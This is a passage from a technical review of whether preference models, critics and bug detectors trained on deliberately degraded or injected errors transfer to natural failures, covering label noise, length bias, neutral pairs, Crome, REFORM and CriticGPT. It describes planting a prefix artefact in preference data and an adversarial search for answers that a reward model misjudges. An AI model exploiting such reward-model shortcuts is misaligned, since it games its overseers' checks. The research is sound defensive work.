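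With 30% of the labels swapped, an 86-million-parameter preference model lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy on untouched test pairs. The average margin between its scores for the better and worse answers shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% swapped labels for this model, and at about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. This is expected from the loss function. If a share s of the labels on otherwise clear-cut pairs is wrong, the margin that minimizes the loss is log[(1 − s)/s], which is 2.2 at 10%, 0.85 at 30% and 0 at 50%. The better answer therefore still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the margin shrinks as s rises.

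Meanwhile, the scores became more correlated with length. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped, but it fell to 0.15 at 50%. The paper's main text reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the answers. The comparable Pearson increase is from 0.16 to 0.29.

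In the two-feature example, random swapping wouldn't produce an ordering by length, because it would shrink both weights equally. Perhaps a network can still learn length from noisy labels when it can no longer learn quality. But when 50% of the pairs are swapped, the labels carry no information about length either, so the ordering must come from the network itself or from chance.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the 86-million-parameter model reversed 40% of its test preferences. When the swaps were made on the 30% with the largest margins, it reversed 23%. Among degraded responses, borderline edits, such as halving a dose to an amount that is still normal, are the most likely to be mislabeled, so a low overall error rate might do more damage than expected.

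The study also had the preference models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and a model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The model trained with 50% of its labels swapped picked no better than random. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

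### How neutral pairs work

Neutral pairs can separate length from quality. Take two equally good answers that differ by 100 words, a difference of (0, 1). The target probability is one half, and the loss is

−½ log σ(w_a) − ½ log σ(−w_a).

This is the same as including the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. The gradient for the length weight w_a is σ(w_a) − ½, which has the same sign as w_a, so gradient descent always moves the weight toward zero. At w_a = 2 the gradient is 0.38. A degraded pair at weights (1, 2) pulls the other way by only 0.013, because the model already gets that pair right with high confidence.

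If training starts from zero with equal numbers of degraded and neutral pairs, the length weight first climbs to about 0.8 because the degraded pairs dominate early on. It then declines while the quality weight keeps growing. When the quality weight reaches 3, the length weight is about 0.25, and the natural pair that the model used to get wrong has a margin of 2.75. When the quality weight reaches 5, the length weight is about 0.05. The neutral pairs contain no information about quality, but they remove length as an easier way to fit the degraded pairs.

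The two answers in a neutral pair have to be equally good. If the longer one contains a useful warning, labelling the pair a tie teaches the model to disregard warnings. Neutral pairs also help only with artefacts they contain, so balancing length may still leave a preference model that relies on odd numbers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* similarly criticises earlier remedies, most of which target a single bias or measure only linear correlations.

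The example also assumes that "quality" is a single feature, but detecting a missing ending and detecting an interaction between two medicines may depend on quite different features. Neutral pairs can stop a model from relying on length, but they can't teach it about an error that none of the degraded answers contain.

### A planted prefix

Liu and colleagues tested an artefact by planting it in a set of 700,000 preference pairs. With a probability of 10%, they put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of the preferred answer. They then trained a preference model based on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. It reads both answers together and picks one rather than scoring each separately, but it can exploit the same shortcut.

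For the test, Gemma wrote 8 or 64 answers to each question, and the researchers added the prefix to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. The preference model then chose the best answer. A model that ignored the prefix would choose a prefixed answer about as often as the prefix occurred. A model that always favoured the prefix would choose a prefixed answer whenever one was available. If 5% of answers had the prefix, that would be 34% of the time with 8 answers and 96% with 64.

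The prefix swayed the ordinary preference model more easily than it swayed one trained with the team's remedy. The same was true when the team planted bold type and an emoji. The density ratio explains why a rate as low as 10% can be enough. The prefix appears on a tenth of the winners and hardly any of the losers, so wherever it appears, it is almost conclusive evidence of a winner.

The remedy reuses answers to other questions. For each question, the team took the preferred and the rejected answer from two other, randomly chosen examples. That gives four off-topic answers and 14 new pairs:

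- In eight pairs, one of the question's own two answers beats an off-topic answer.
- In six pairs, two off-topic answers tie.

In the eight pairs with a winner, the prefix appears equally often on the winning and losing sides, because the off-topic answers include preferred ones that carry it. Adding the original pair makes the odds 5 to 4 that a prefixed answer wins, so the prefix is no longer a strong predictor of the winner. The researchers then ran the ordinary model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2.

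On the original data without planted artefacts, this remedy raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on the difficult chat pairs, from 51.5% to 65.6%. Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team also tuned Gemma with each preference model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, Gemma's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary preference model and 52.5% with the robust one, and its average answer length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

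The ties contributed little to this. Without them, the win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher, at 8.44 compared with 8.31. The pairs with a winner probably already provided most of the balance. Neutral pairs may still be useful to a developer whose negatives all come from one corruption method, since those data may lack that balance.

The remedy is difficult to apply to degraded responses. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own question, so they let it beat off-topic answers. The 10,000 mg answer would then beat a safe but off-topic answer about storing rice. They acknowledge that safety doesn't always depend on the question, yet a safe and an unsafe answer would be labelled a tie if both were off-topic. They suggest filtering the new pairs with a separate safety model. With deliberately degraded answers, it would be simpler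 to leave out every pair in which the degraded answer wins.

### Preference models that barely use the question

The off-topic pairs force a preference model to use the question, which ordinary training doesn't require. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that two particular answers usually occur together under only one question, so a model can lower its loss on them without using the question. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public preference model, by replacing the questions in two of its training datasets with random ones. The margins between the model's scores for the answers remained centred on their original values.

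They then split each margin into a part that depends on the question and a part that doesn't. The second part is the amount that, when subtracted from the margin, makes the model's average preference across plausible questions exactly one half. During training they postpone pairs with a large question-free part, which improved the model's performance on standard tests. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has a similar aim and uses a decoder that links answers to their questions. To check the decoder's sensitivity to style, it includes preferred answers that GPT-4o-mini had restyled while keeping the facts.

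A more direct test, in mathematics, leaves out the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models trained on correct and incorrect solutions rather than on preference pairs. The models chose the best of several solutions, and the paper averaged the results over four sets of problems.

| Reward model | Solutions to choose from | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Wrong question |
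|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-based, 8B, scores whole solutions | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Removing the question barely reduced the Skywork models' gain from selection, but that gain was only two or three points. The Llama-based model's gain fell from ten points to seven. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models score solutions on coherence, not on whether they answer the problem, is too strong for these results. A wrong question eliminated nearly all the gain for the two larger models, so they evidently use the question when it is there. Written solutions also tend to repeat the numbers in the problem, so deleting the question doesn't remove all the information in it.

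*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a preference model takes the question into account when it compares answers. It pairs the same set of four answers with four different questions, each of which calls for a different answer. For example, one question asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A model that ignored the question would get half the pairwise comparisons right, because each pair of answers appears under two questions with opposite winners. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent preference model, averaged 70%, so it does use the question but often fails to change its choice when the question changes.

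Developers can run the same check on degraded pairs by hiding the question and measuring how often a preference model still picks the clean answer. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is relying on an artefact, since 10,000 mg of paracetamol is a dangerous dose whatever the user asked. But "Take 1,000 mg" is wrong for the user with the cold remedy only because of what she wrote in her question. If a model can sort nearly all the degraded pairs without seeing the questions, those pairs give it little training in catching errors that depend on the question.

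## Preference models trained on degraded answers and tested on real preferences

Degraded pairs give a preference model shortcuts, but it may still learn enough about quality to be useful. Researchers can test this by training the model on artificial pairs and scoring it on unaltered answers. In the RMBoost experiments, models trained only on artificial pairs scored two to three points lower than models trained on human pairs. Three studies from 2026 compare artificial and natural training material for tutoring replies, reasoning about sounds, and book reviews. Only the tutoring study trains a preference model. The other two tune a language model directly on the pairs, so they test whether the model's answers improve, but not whether it can recognise a bad answer.

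### Tutoring replies

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained preference models to choose between two replies to a student who has made a mistake in a maths problem. A good reply points to the mistake and gives a hint, while a poor one might praise the wrong answer or give away the solution.

Petukhova and Kochmar took their natural pairs from MRBench, a set of 192 dialogues with eight or nine replies each, written by people and by language models. Annotators had already rated every reply on eight qualities. Petukhova and Kochmar combined each reply's ratings into a weighted total, ranked the replies by that total, and used the ranking to label 2,979 training pairs.

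To create the artificial pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 edited MRBench replies, making good ones worse in one respect, for example by revealing the answer, and weak ones better. This produced 11,346 training pairs. Two annotators checked about 126 pairs each and agreed with the intended label 97% and 92% of the time. When Claude chose between two natural replies, it agreed with people on only 66% of pairs, although many of those pairs were close calls.

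The test set had 414 pairs of unedited replies. Four annotators had compared 337 of these pairs, and the researchers inferred the preferences for the rest (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Artificial | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 69% | 70% | 67% |

One percentage point here is about four test pairs, and the sampling error is about 4.5 points either way, so the table shows no difference between the two sources. But the artificial set was nearly four times as large. The smallest model also made largely different mistakes depending on which pairs it was trained on. Only about 30% of the mistakes overlapped, which is about what chance would produce if two models each got 31% of pairs wrong independently. The two kinds of pairs therefore seem to have taught the model different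 things.

Only 2,890 of the artificial pairs set a good reply against a copy with one quality made worse, so this isn't a clean test of degraded negatives. In 4,186 pairs, the loser is a natural reply and the winner is Claude's improved version of it. Another 3,416 compare two improved versions, and in the last 854 the loser is factually wrong or poor in general. The mixture may have helped, because signs of Claude's editing mark the loser in one group and the winner in another, so a model can't predict the winner well just by detecting them.

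Petukhova and Kochmar also added single groups of edits to the natural pairs and retrained the 0.5B model, which had scored 68% without them.

| Quality that Claude edited | Good replies made worse | Weak replies made better |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the student's misunderstanding | 71% | 74% |
| Clarity and coherence | 73% | 69% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 71% | 69% |
| Pointing out the mistake | not reported | 74% |
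| Keeping the answer back | 67% | not made |

Adding degraded copies raised accuracy in three of the four groups with a reported result, and neither direction of editing was consistently better. The paper emphasises the two scores of 74%, which are significantly above 68% by its own tests. Some of this six-point gain is probably luck, because the two scores are the highest from 14 combinations, all tested on the same 414 pairs, and the two larger models gained at most one point from the same additions.

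The test set made a bigger difference than the training pairs. One of the two models that scored 74% reached 83% on Bridge, a dataset that compares replies from expert teachers with those from novices. The novices often wrote little more than "try again". A developer who tested only on such weak negatives would have overestimated the model.

### Wrong reasoning about sounds

In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared artificial errors with a model's own. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that takes an audio clip and a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. To create the artificial errors, they gave a larger text model a detailed description of the clip and a correct piece of reasoning, and had it write an incorrect version of similar length and format, based on a plausible mishearing. To collect natural errors, they ran the original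 Qwen model on the questions and kept its reasoning whenever the answer was wrong.

They first trained the model on correct reasoning, then tuned it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs in which the wrong reasoning was the negative. The table gives the model's accuracy on three tests of audio understanding.

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning only | 76.3% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
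| Plus DPO with the model's own errors | 77.9% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| Plus DPO with artificial errors | 78.2% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

The artificial errors worked as well as the natural ones. Kim and colleagues say the artificial errors generally work better, but the largest gap is 0.3 points and each figure comes from a single training run. DPO added less than two points in total, so the source of the negatives could make little difference.

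In a second experiment, the model learned to write the wrong reasoning and then correct it, so the error was part of the text it imitated. Artificial errors gave higher accuracy than natural ones on MMAU (74.6% against 72.9%) and MMAR (60.2% against 58.3%), but lower accuracy on MMSU (63.3% against 64.4%). The larger number of artificial examples could explain the gains. From 50,000 questions, the artificial method yielded 31,400 usable traces, while one round of sampling from the model yielded 4,100. A second round added 4,300, of which 1,800 were for questions already covered. The larger yield is useful to developers, but it makes it harder to tell whether an artificial error is as instructive as a natural one.

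The "natural" errors had also gone stale by the time of DPO. The researchers measured how likely the model was to write each kind of reasoning, and their figures convert into a typical probability per token:

| Wrong reasoning | Original model | After training on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 46% | 20% |
| Artificial | 8% | 14% |

The first round of training made the model's old errors less typical of its output and the artificial errors more typical, probably because the artificial errors copy the format of the correct reasoning. Neither set was on-policy by then. A stricter comparison would have used new errors collected from the model just before DPO.

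Annotators also listened to a sample of the clips and judged 77% of the artificial errors to be believable mishearings. Pairs of annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.07), so the 77% figure is weak evidence that the errors are realistic.

### Other customers' book reviews

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, tuned LLaMA2-7B to write reviews in the style of particular Amazon customers. One experiment compares using real reviews by other customers as negatives with using reviews written by a language model. Neither kind of negative is degraded in this report's sense. For example, another customer's review may be excellent but wrong for the target customer.

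The tests measure how closely the tuned model's text matches the customer's real review. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence of words, and METEOR also counts related words as matches.

| Training method | Negatives | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Other customers | 0.360 | 0.152 | 0.323 |
| Standard DPO | Model-written | 0.332 | 0.135 | 0.314 |
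| The paper's method | Other customers | 0.375 | 0.162 | 0.344 |
| The paper's method | Model-written | 0.386 | 0.176 | 0.299 |

With standard DPO, real reviews were better on all three measures. With the paper's own method, model-written reviews raised both ROUGE scores but lowered METEOR by 13%. That method uses ROUGE to choose its training pairs, so it is partly built to raise ROUGE scores. Jin and colleagues conclude that model-written negatives can replace real ones and are sometimes better, but the METEOR and standard DPO results don't support such a general claim.

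The model-written reviews are also closer to natural failures than the customers' reviews. For standard DPO, the base model wrote them while attempting the task, with no instruction to do it badly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether deliberately degraded answers can replace a model's own mistakes.

### When both answers are weak

Geng and colleagues explain their result with two smaller models by the delta learning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a consistent difference in quality within pairs can be enough for training, even if copying the better answers would make the model worse. By this reasoning, a degraded pair need not contain an excellent answer to be useful.

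Suppose that skill runs from 0 to 1. The model being trained is at 0.7, the better answers at 0.5 and the worse ones at 0.3. If the model imitates the better answers, it moves down toward 0.5. Preference training instead pushes it in the direction from worse to better, which is upward, so the model can rise above 0.7. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which the gap between two weak teachers improves a stronger student.

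The argument requires the other differences between the answers to cancel out. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by 0.2 in quality and by 1 in some stylistic feature. If the better answer has more of that feature in half the pairs and less in the other half, the style differences average to zero and the quality difference remains. Two ordinary models may come close to this if their styles are similar. But if a corruption method changes the feature in the same way every time, the average style difference stays at 1, alongside the 0.2 difference in quality. The experiment with bold headings shows this risk.

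The hypothesis doesn't require the worse answer to come from a weaker model. A degraded copy could work just as well if quality were the only consistent difference. But the large-scale result that matched Tülu 3 used answers from weaker models, which contain mistakes those models made without being told to. The model being trained may still make some of the same mistakes. Training it to avoid an inserted error such as "Take 10,000 mg" is less useful if it would never have written that.

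The result also concerns a policy, the language model that writes the answers. A policy can improve if training moves it in roughly the right direction, but a preference model has to rank answers from many sources, including some better than any in its training pairs. It could fit the 3B and 1.5B answers by learning to recognise the larger model's style. A direct test of degraded negatives would keep the 3B model's answers as the winners, replace the 1.5B model's answers with degraded copies of those winners, and train both a policy and a preference model.

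### Adding edits and neutral pairs: Crome

A developer can add pairs that counteract artefacts instead of relying on the artefacts to average out. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, combines edits to single qualities with pairs of answers that are placed under unrelated questions and labelled as ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then edits answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers make ties from both the original and the edited pairs. They filter the new pairs and train a preference model on the new and original pairs together, giving the loss for ties the same weight as the usual pairwise loss.

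The results below are for a version of Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together. RRM is the method that adds answers written for other questions. reWordBench changes RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code.

| Training | UltraFeedback (held out) | RewardBench | RewardBench safety | reWordBench |
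|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

Crome's RewardBench average varied by about 0.1 points across three training runs, so chance can't explain its gain over RRM. The gain was smaller when the model scored each answer separately (83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome), and accuracy on the difficult chat pairs fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

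Crome brought no improvement on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which contain unedited answers, though noise in the GPT-4 labels could hide a small one. RewardBench tests natural failures less directly because some of its negatives are artificial. Much of its reasoning category pairs correct code with copies in which people inserted bugs, and much of its difficult chat category uses answers to altered instructions. Training on edited answers may help more with such pairs than with mistakes that models make naturally.

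Every version of Crome that included neutral pairs did better than the version with quality edits alone. Neutral pairs made with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labeling the two a tie.

Part of the overall gain may come from Gemini's knowledge, since the comparison models were not given any Gemini-written data. Crome still reached 85.2% on RewardBench when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, but Gemma is also three times the size of the model being trained. A better control would give the ordinary preference model an equal number of extra natural pairs, with Gemini choosing the winners.

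Srivastava and colleagues come closest to testing natural failures. Their experiment used prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety test. Gemma-2-9B wrote between 2 and 32 answers to each prompt, and each preference model chose one. The table shows how often the chosen answer complied with a harmful request.

| Answers to choose from | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
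| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome chose fewer harmful answers, and the answers it chose refused harmless requests about as often as the other models' choices did (6.0% with 32 answers, against 5.8% for the ordinary model and 6.3% for RRM). All three models chose harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from. With 32 answers, Crome's advantage over the ordinary model was under three points, compared with nearly ten in RewardBench's safety category. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but Crome still chose some harmful natural answers despite its large gain on the benchmark.

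### Searching for the preference model's mistakes: REFORM

Crome's edits start from a language model's list of important qualities, but a preference model may have weaknesses that no such list covers. REFORM, described by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the preference model's own scores to search for those weaknesses.

The search for a bad answer with a high score starts with a language model that tends to produce bad answers, for instance one trained on pairs with the labels reversed. At each step the model proposes its most probable next tokens. The procedure scores the text so far with each candidate added and picks the token with the highest score, adjusted by a term meant to keep the text fluent. The search for a good answer with a low score uses a normally trained language model and picks low-scoring tokens instead.

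They apply this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had linked to a strong influence on training. They keep a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good answer, and a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one. They then add these answers to the training data with their intended labels and retrain the preference model from scratch.

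Degraded pairs have a common weakness: once a preference model has learned to reject 10,000 mg, more copies of that error add almost nothing to the loss. REFORM avoids this because the model initially ranks all the new pairs incorrectly, so each one gives a strong training signal.

The filter can also concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose the search produces 1,000 answers that are meant to be bad, but 50 of them are fine. If the preference model ranks 90% of each group correctly, it will disagree with the label on 95 of the 950 bad answers and 45 of the 50 good ones. The filter keeps those 140 answers, and 32% of them have the wrong label. The real share may be lower, because the search is designed to find more of the preference model's real mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to assess whether the answers fit their labels, but trained on them without another round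 of human checking, which they suggest adding.

The REFORM paper tested its method on two safety-related datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU's BeaverTails, with preference models based on Mistral 7B. REFORM's search was better than random or prompted edits at finding good answers with low scores, but these simpler methods were also effective at finding bad answers with high scores. The paper then altered the test answers by adding padding, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, and repeating harmful phrases. On average, models retrained with REFORM lost less accuracy after these changes than ordinary models or models trained with RRM.

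Resistance to misspellings is useful, but it doesn't show that a preference model can recognise natural failures. REFORM looks for text that the preference model misjudges, which a language model may never write by itself. A language model can start to produce such text when a developer tunes it hard against the preference model's scores, because tuning also finds answers that score too well. A chatbot that overlooks the paracetamol in a cold remedy makes a different kind of mistake, which REFORM's search may never find. Neither the Crome nor the REFORM experiments measure how many natural failures of a given type the preference model catches before and after the additional training.

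### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes only the origin of the negatives and then tests a preference model on natural failures. The tutoring study runs such a test, but its training sets differ in size, labelling and which answers Claude edited. The audio study comes closer to varying only the negatives, but it trains a policy rather than a preference model and doesn't report how many pairs use the model's own errors.

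A matched experiment could use medical questions with one correct answer each. For every question, the researchers would collect a natural failure from a language model and also make a degraded copy of the correct answer. They would then train two preference models from the same starting point:

| | Preference model A | Preference model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same | The same |
| Better answers | The same | The same |
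| Number of pairs | The same | The same |
| Worse answers | Natural failures | Degraded copies |

Both models would be tested on new questions for which experts had labelled the natural failures by type. A separate test on new degraded copies would show whether model B had learned the task it was trained on. If it did well there but missed natural failures that model A caught, the origin of the negatives would be the likely cause. Natural failures from a second language model would show whether model A had only learned patterns specific to the first language model.

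It would also help to vary the corruption method, since careful edits might work as negatives even if truncated answers don't. A third preference model could train on half natural and half degraded negatives, with the same total number of pairs as the other two. Any benefit from mixing then couldn't come from extra data, as it might have with RMBoost.

The test set would have to be larger than the one for tutoring. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the 5% significance level requires about 600 pairs if the two models disagree on a fifth of them. It requires about 1,250 if they disagree on two fifths, which is roughly what the tutoring results suggest.

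## Critics and error detectors trained on inserted errors

A preference model only has to rank answers. An error detector has to flag a mistake in a single piece of work, and a critic also has to describe the mistake in writing. The most direct test of transfer is to train either system on inserted errors, then run it on both inserted and natural ones. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as computer code, arithmetic, logic puzzles and agents that operate a computer, where it is easier to establish what counts as an error than in medical advice or safety.

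### Inserted bugs as a reference for human raters

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and an answer and comments on particular lines. The model is long out of date, but the team tested it on both kinds of bug. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor edits subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes each bug as if reporting it in a code review.
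2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor rates four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. OpenAI trains a preference model on the ratings and uses it to tune the critic.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule in step 2, but the check still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team also updated the critic twice during data collection, so later bugs were checked against a better version.

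The preference model in step 4 compares critiques, so its negatives are critiques, not the edited code. Raters use the inserted bug as a reference for what a good critique should mention. They agreed with each other more often when they had this reference than when they compared critiques of unaltered code.

To test whether the edits left obvious traces, the team trained discriminators, classifiers that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators performed poorly and performance rose smoothly with model size, which rules out trivially detectable traces. A large discriminator could still be detecting either the bug itself or a contractor's style. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they apparently used more than the discriminator's cues.

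The natural bugs came from answers in ChatGPT's ordinary training data that a rater had scored low and flagged for a clear problem. In 62.8% of comparisons on this code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by other contractors, who had typically spent about 50 minutes on each. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time.

The gap between those figures doesn't show how much recall the critic lost. A person had already caught the natural bugs, so as expected, people found them easier, and CriticGPT was compared with stronger human critiques. The preference also reflects several qualities besides recall. CriticGPT reported far more trivial or imaginary problems than the contractors did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

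A comparison with ChatGPT gives better evidence of transfer. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data for about as long as they trained CriticGPT, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the natural bugs. They also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, though GPT-4 scored that comparison instead of people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a worse preference model. Dropping the edited code may also have left the critics with much less training data.

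But CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The ratings could have encouraged this, because a comment on such an error would rarely match the reference bug and might look like a quibble. On natural bugs, the tuned critic could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had far more training. OpenAI compensated with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and favoured those with more comments. The 62.8% figure includes this search. The team calls the inserted bugs "quite different" from natural errors and proposes training models to insert more realistic ones.

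In another test, the critic reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of the difference could come from the critic choosing the answers to review, or from a persuasive critique swaying the rater.

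Critiques from an early critic, without the search, did not significantly help contractors with harder natural errors. The team sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems, paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one. The natural bugs in the main test were easy to collect because a first rater had already complained about them, but this meant the test left out bugs that people overlook.

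### The right kind of error in the wrong place

An inserted error can have the same form as a natural one and still be much easier to detect. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied small errors in Python programs, such as returning `width * width` instead of `width * height`. Earlier detectors, trained on automatically injected errors, often scored above 90% on other injected errors, but under 10% of their warnings in real software projects were correct.

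He and colleagues trained a detector for wrong variables in the same way, and it was almost perfect on injected bugs. When they replaced those bugs with ones that programmers had made and later fixed, precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56. They had found the real bugs by searching the projects' histories for changes that matched the injection rules, so both sets contained the same kinds of edit. The sets differed in which variable was wrong and what had replaced it. A random choice might put a file name where a number belongs, whereas a programmer is probably more likely to confuse two numbers with similar roles. A detector that has learned to spot odd combinations would miss the programmer's mistake.

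*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* found a similar loss when models had to notice mistakes in written-out solutions. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained one copy of a small language model on correct solutions only. From the mistakes that such copies made, they wrote rules for injecting errors, such as dropping a carry in an addition.
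2. They trained a second copy on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. A fixed phrase admitting a mistake followed each wrong step, and then came the correct step. They left the wrong step out of the loss, so the model practised the admission and the correction without practising the error.
3. For the test, they took a solution containing an error, cut it off just after the first wrong step, and had the second copy continue.
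4. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

The errors in the test came either from the injection rules or from the first copy's own solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B), multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), multiplication | 83% | 20% |
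| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B), Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even where Qwen detected most natural errors, it often failed to fix them. Its correction rate in multiplication fell from 99% to 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the wrong step.

For multiplication, a lack of similar training examples can't easily explain the drop in recognition. The researchers took 100 natural errors per model and ran the injection rules 10,000 times at the step where each error occurred. The rules reproduced 95.3% of Qwen's errors exactly, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of those of a third model, Llama 3.2. A single match in 10,000 runs counted as a reproduction, but many errors came up far more often. The rules gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also kept more of its recognition, so a closer match may have helped, but two models are too few to establish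 that. The paper has no such measurement for Sudoku, where the fall from 94% to 8% could be partly due to rules that missed the natural errors.

The researchers' explanation is that a model's own errors depend on the context. The rules insert errors at random steps, most of which the model would probably have got right. It can detect these errors because it would have written something else. When the model makes its own error, the wrong result is also the one it predicts, so it detects no problem. Qwen's tendency to repeat the wrong step fits this explanation.

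Checking a multiplication step might simply be as hard as doing it, so the experiments also included Sudoku, where it takes little work to see that a number already appears in a row. Error recognition still collapsed. For Qwen on multiplication, neither adding randomness to the model's output nor giving the admission and correction more weight in training made a significant difference.

Training on injected errors raised the solve rate in multiplication by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, it raised the solve rate by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama but did not raise it for Gemma.

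These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on toy problems, and each had to correct a solution while writing it. A separate grader may be able to solve problems that the model it grades cannot, and the explanation above would not apply there. It is more likely to apply when a developer builds the grader from the same base model as the system it checks. The experiment was also not quite a test of pure self-correction, because the natural errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions, not from the copy under test.

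### Rare errors and the case for a second round of training

The bug detectors also struggled because real bugs are rare, a problem that more realistic errors alone would not have solved. When He and colleagues added a large amount of correct code to their real bugs, precision dropped to 3%. Their final test for wrong variables contained 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on injected bugs found about 119 of the bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. As with the rare wrong doses discussed earlier, a false-alarm rate of about 5% produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

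To fix this, they trained the detector in two phases. For wrong-variable bugs, the first phase used 147,409 correct functions and the same number of copies with an injected bug. The second phase used 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions, which taught the detector what real bugs look like and how rarely they occur. The table compares this with other ways of using the data. The second type of bug is a wrong operator, such as `<` in place of `<=`.

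| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Injected and real bugs mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then rare injected bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

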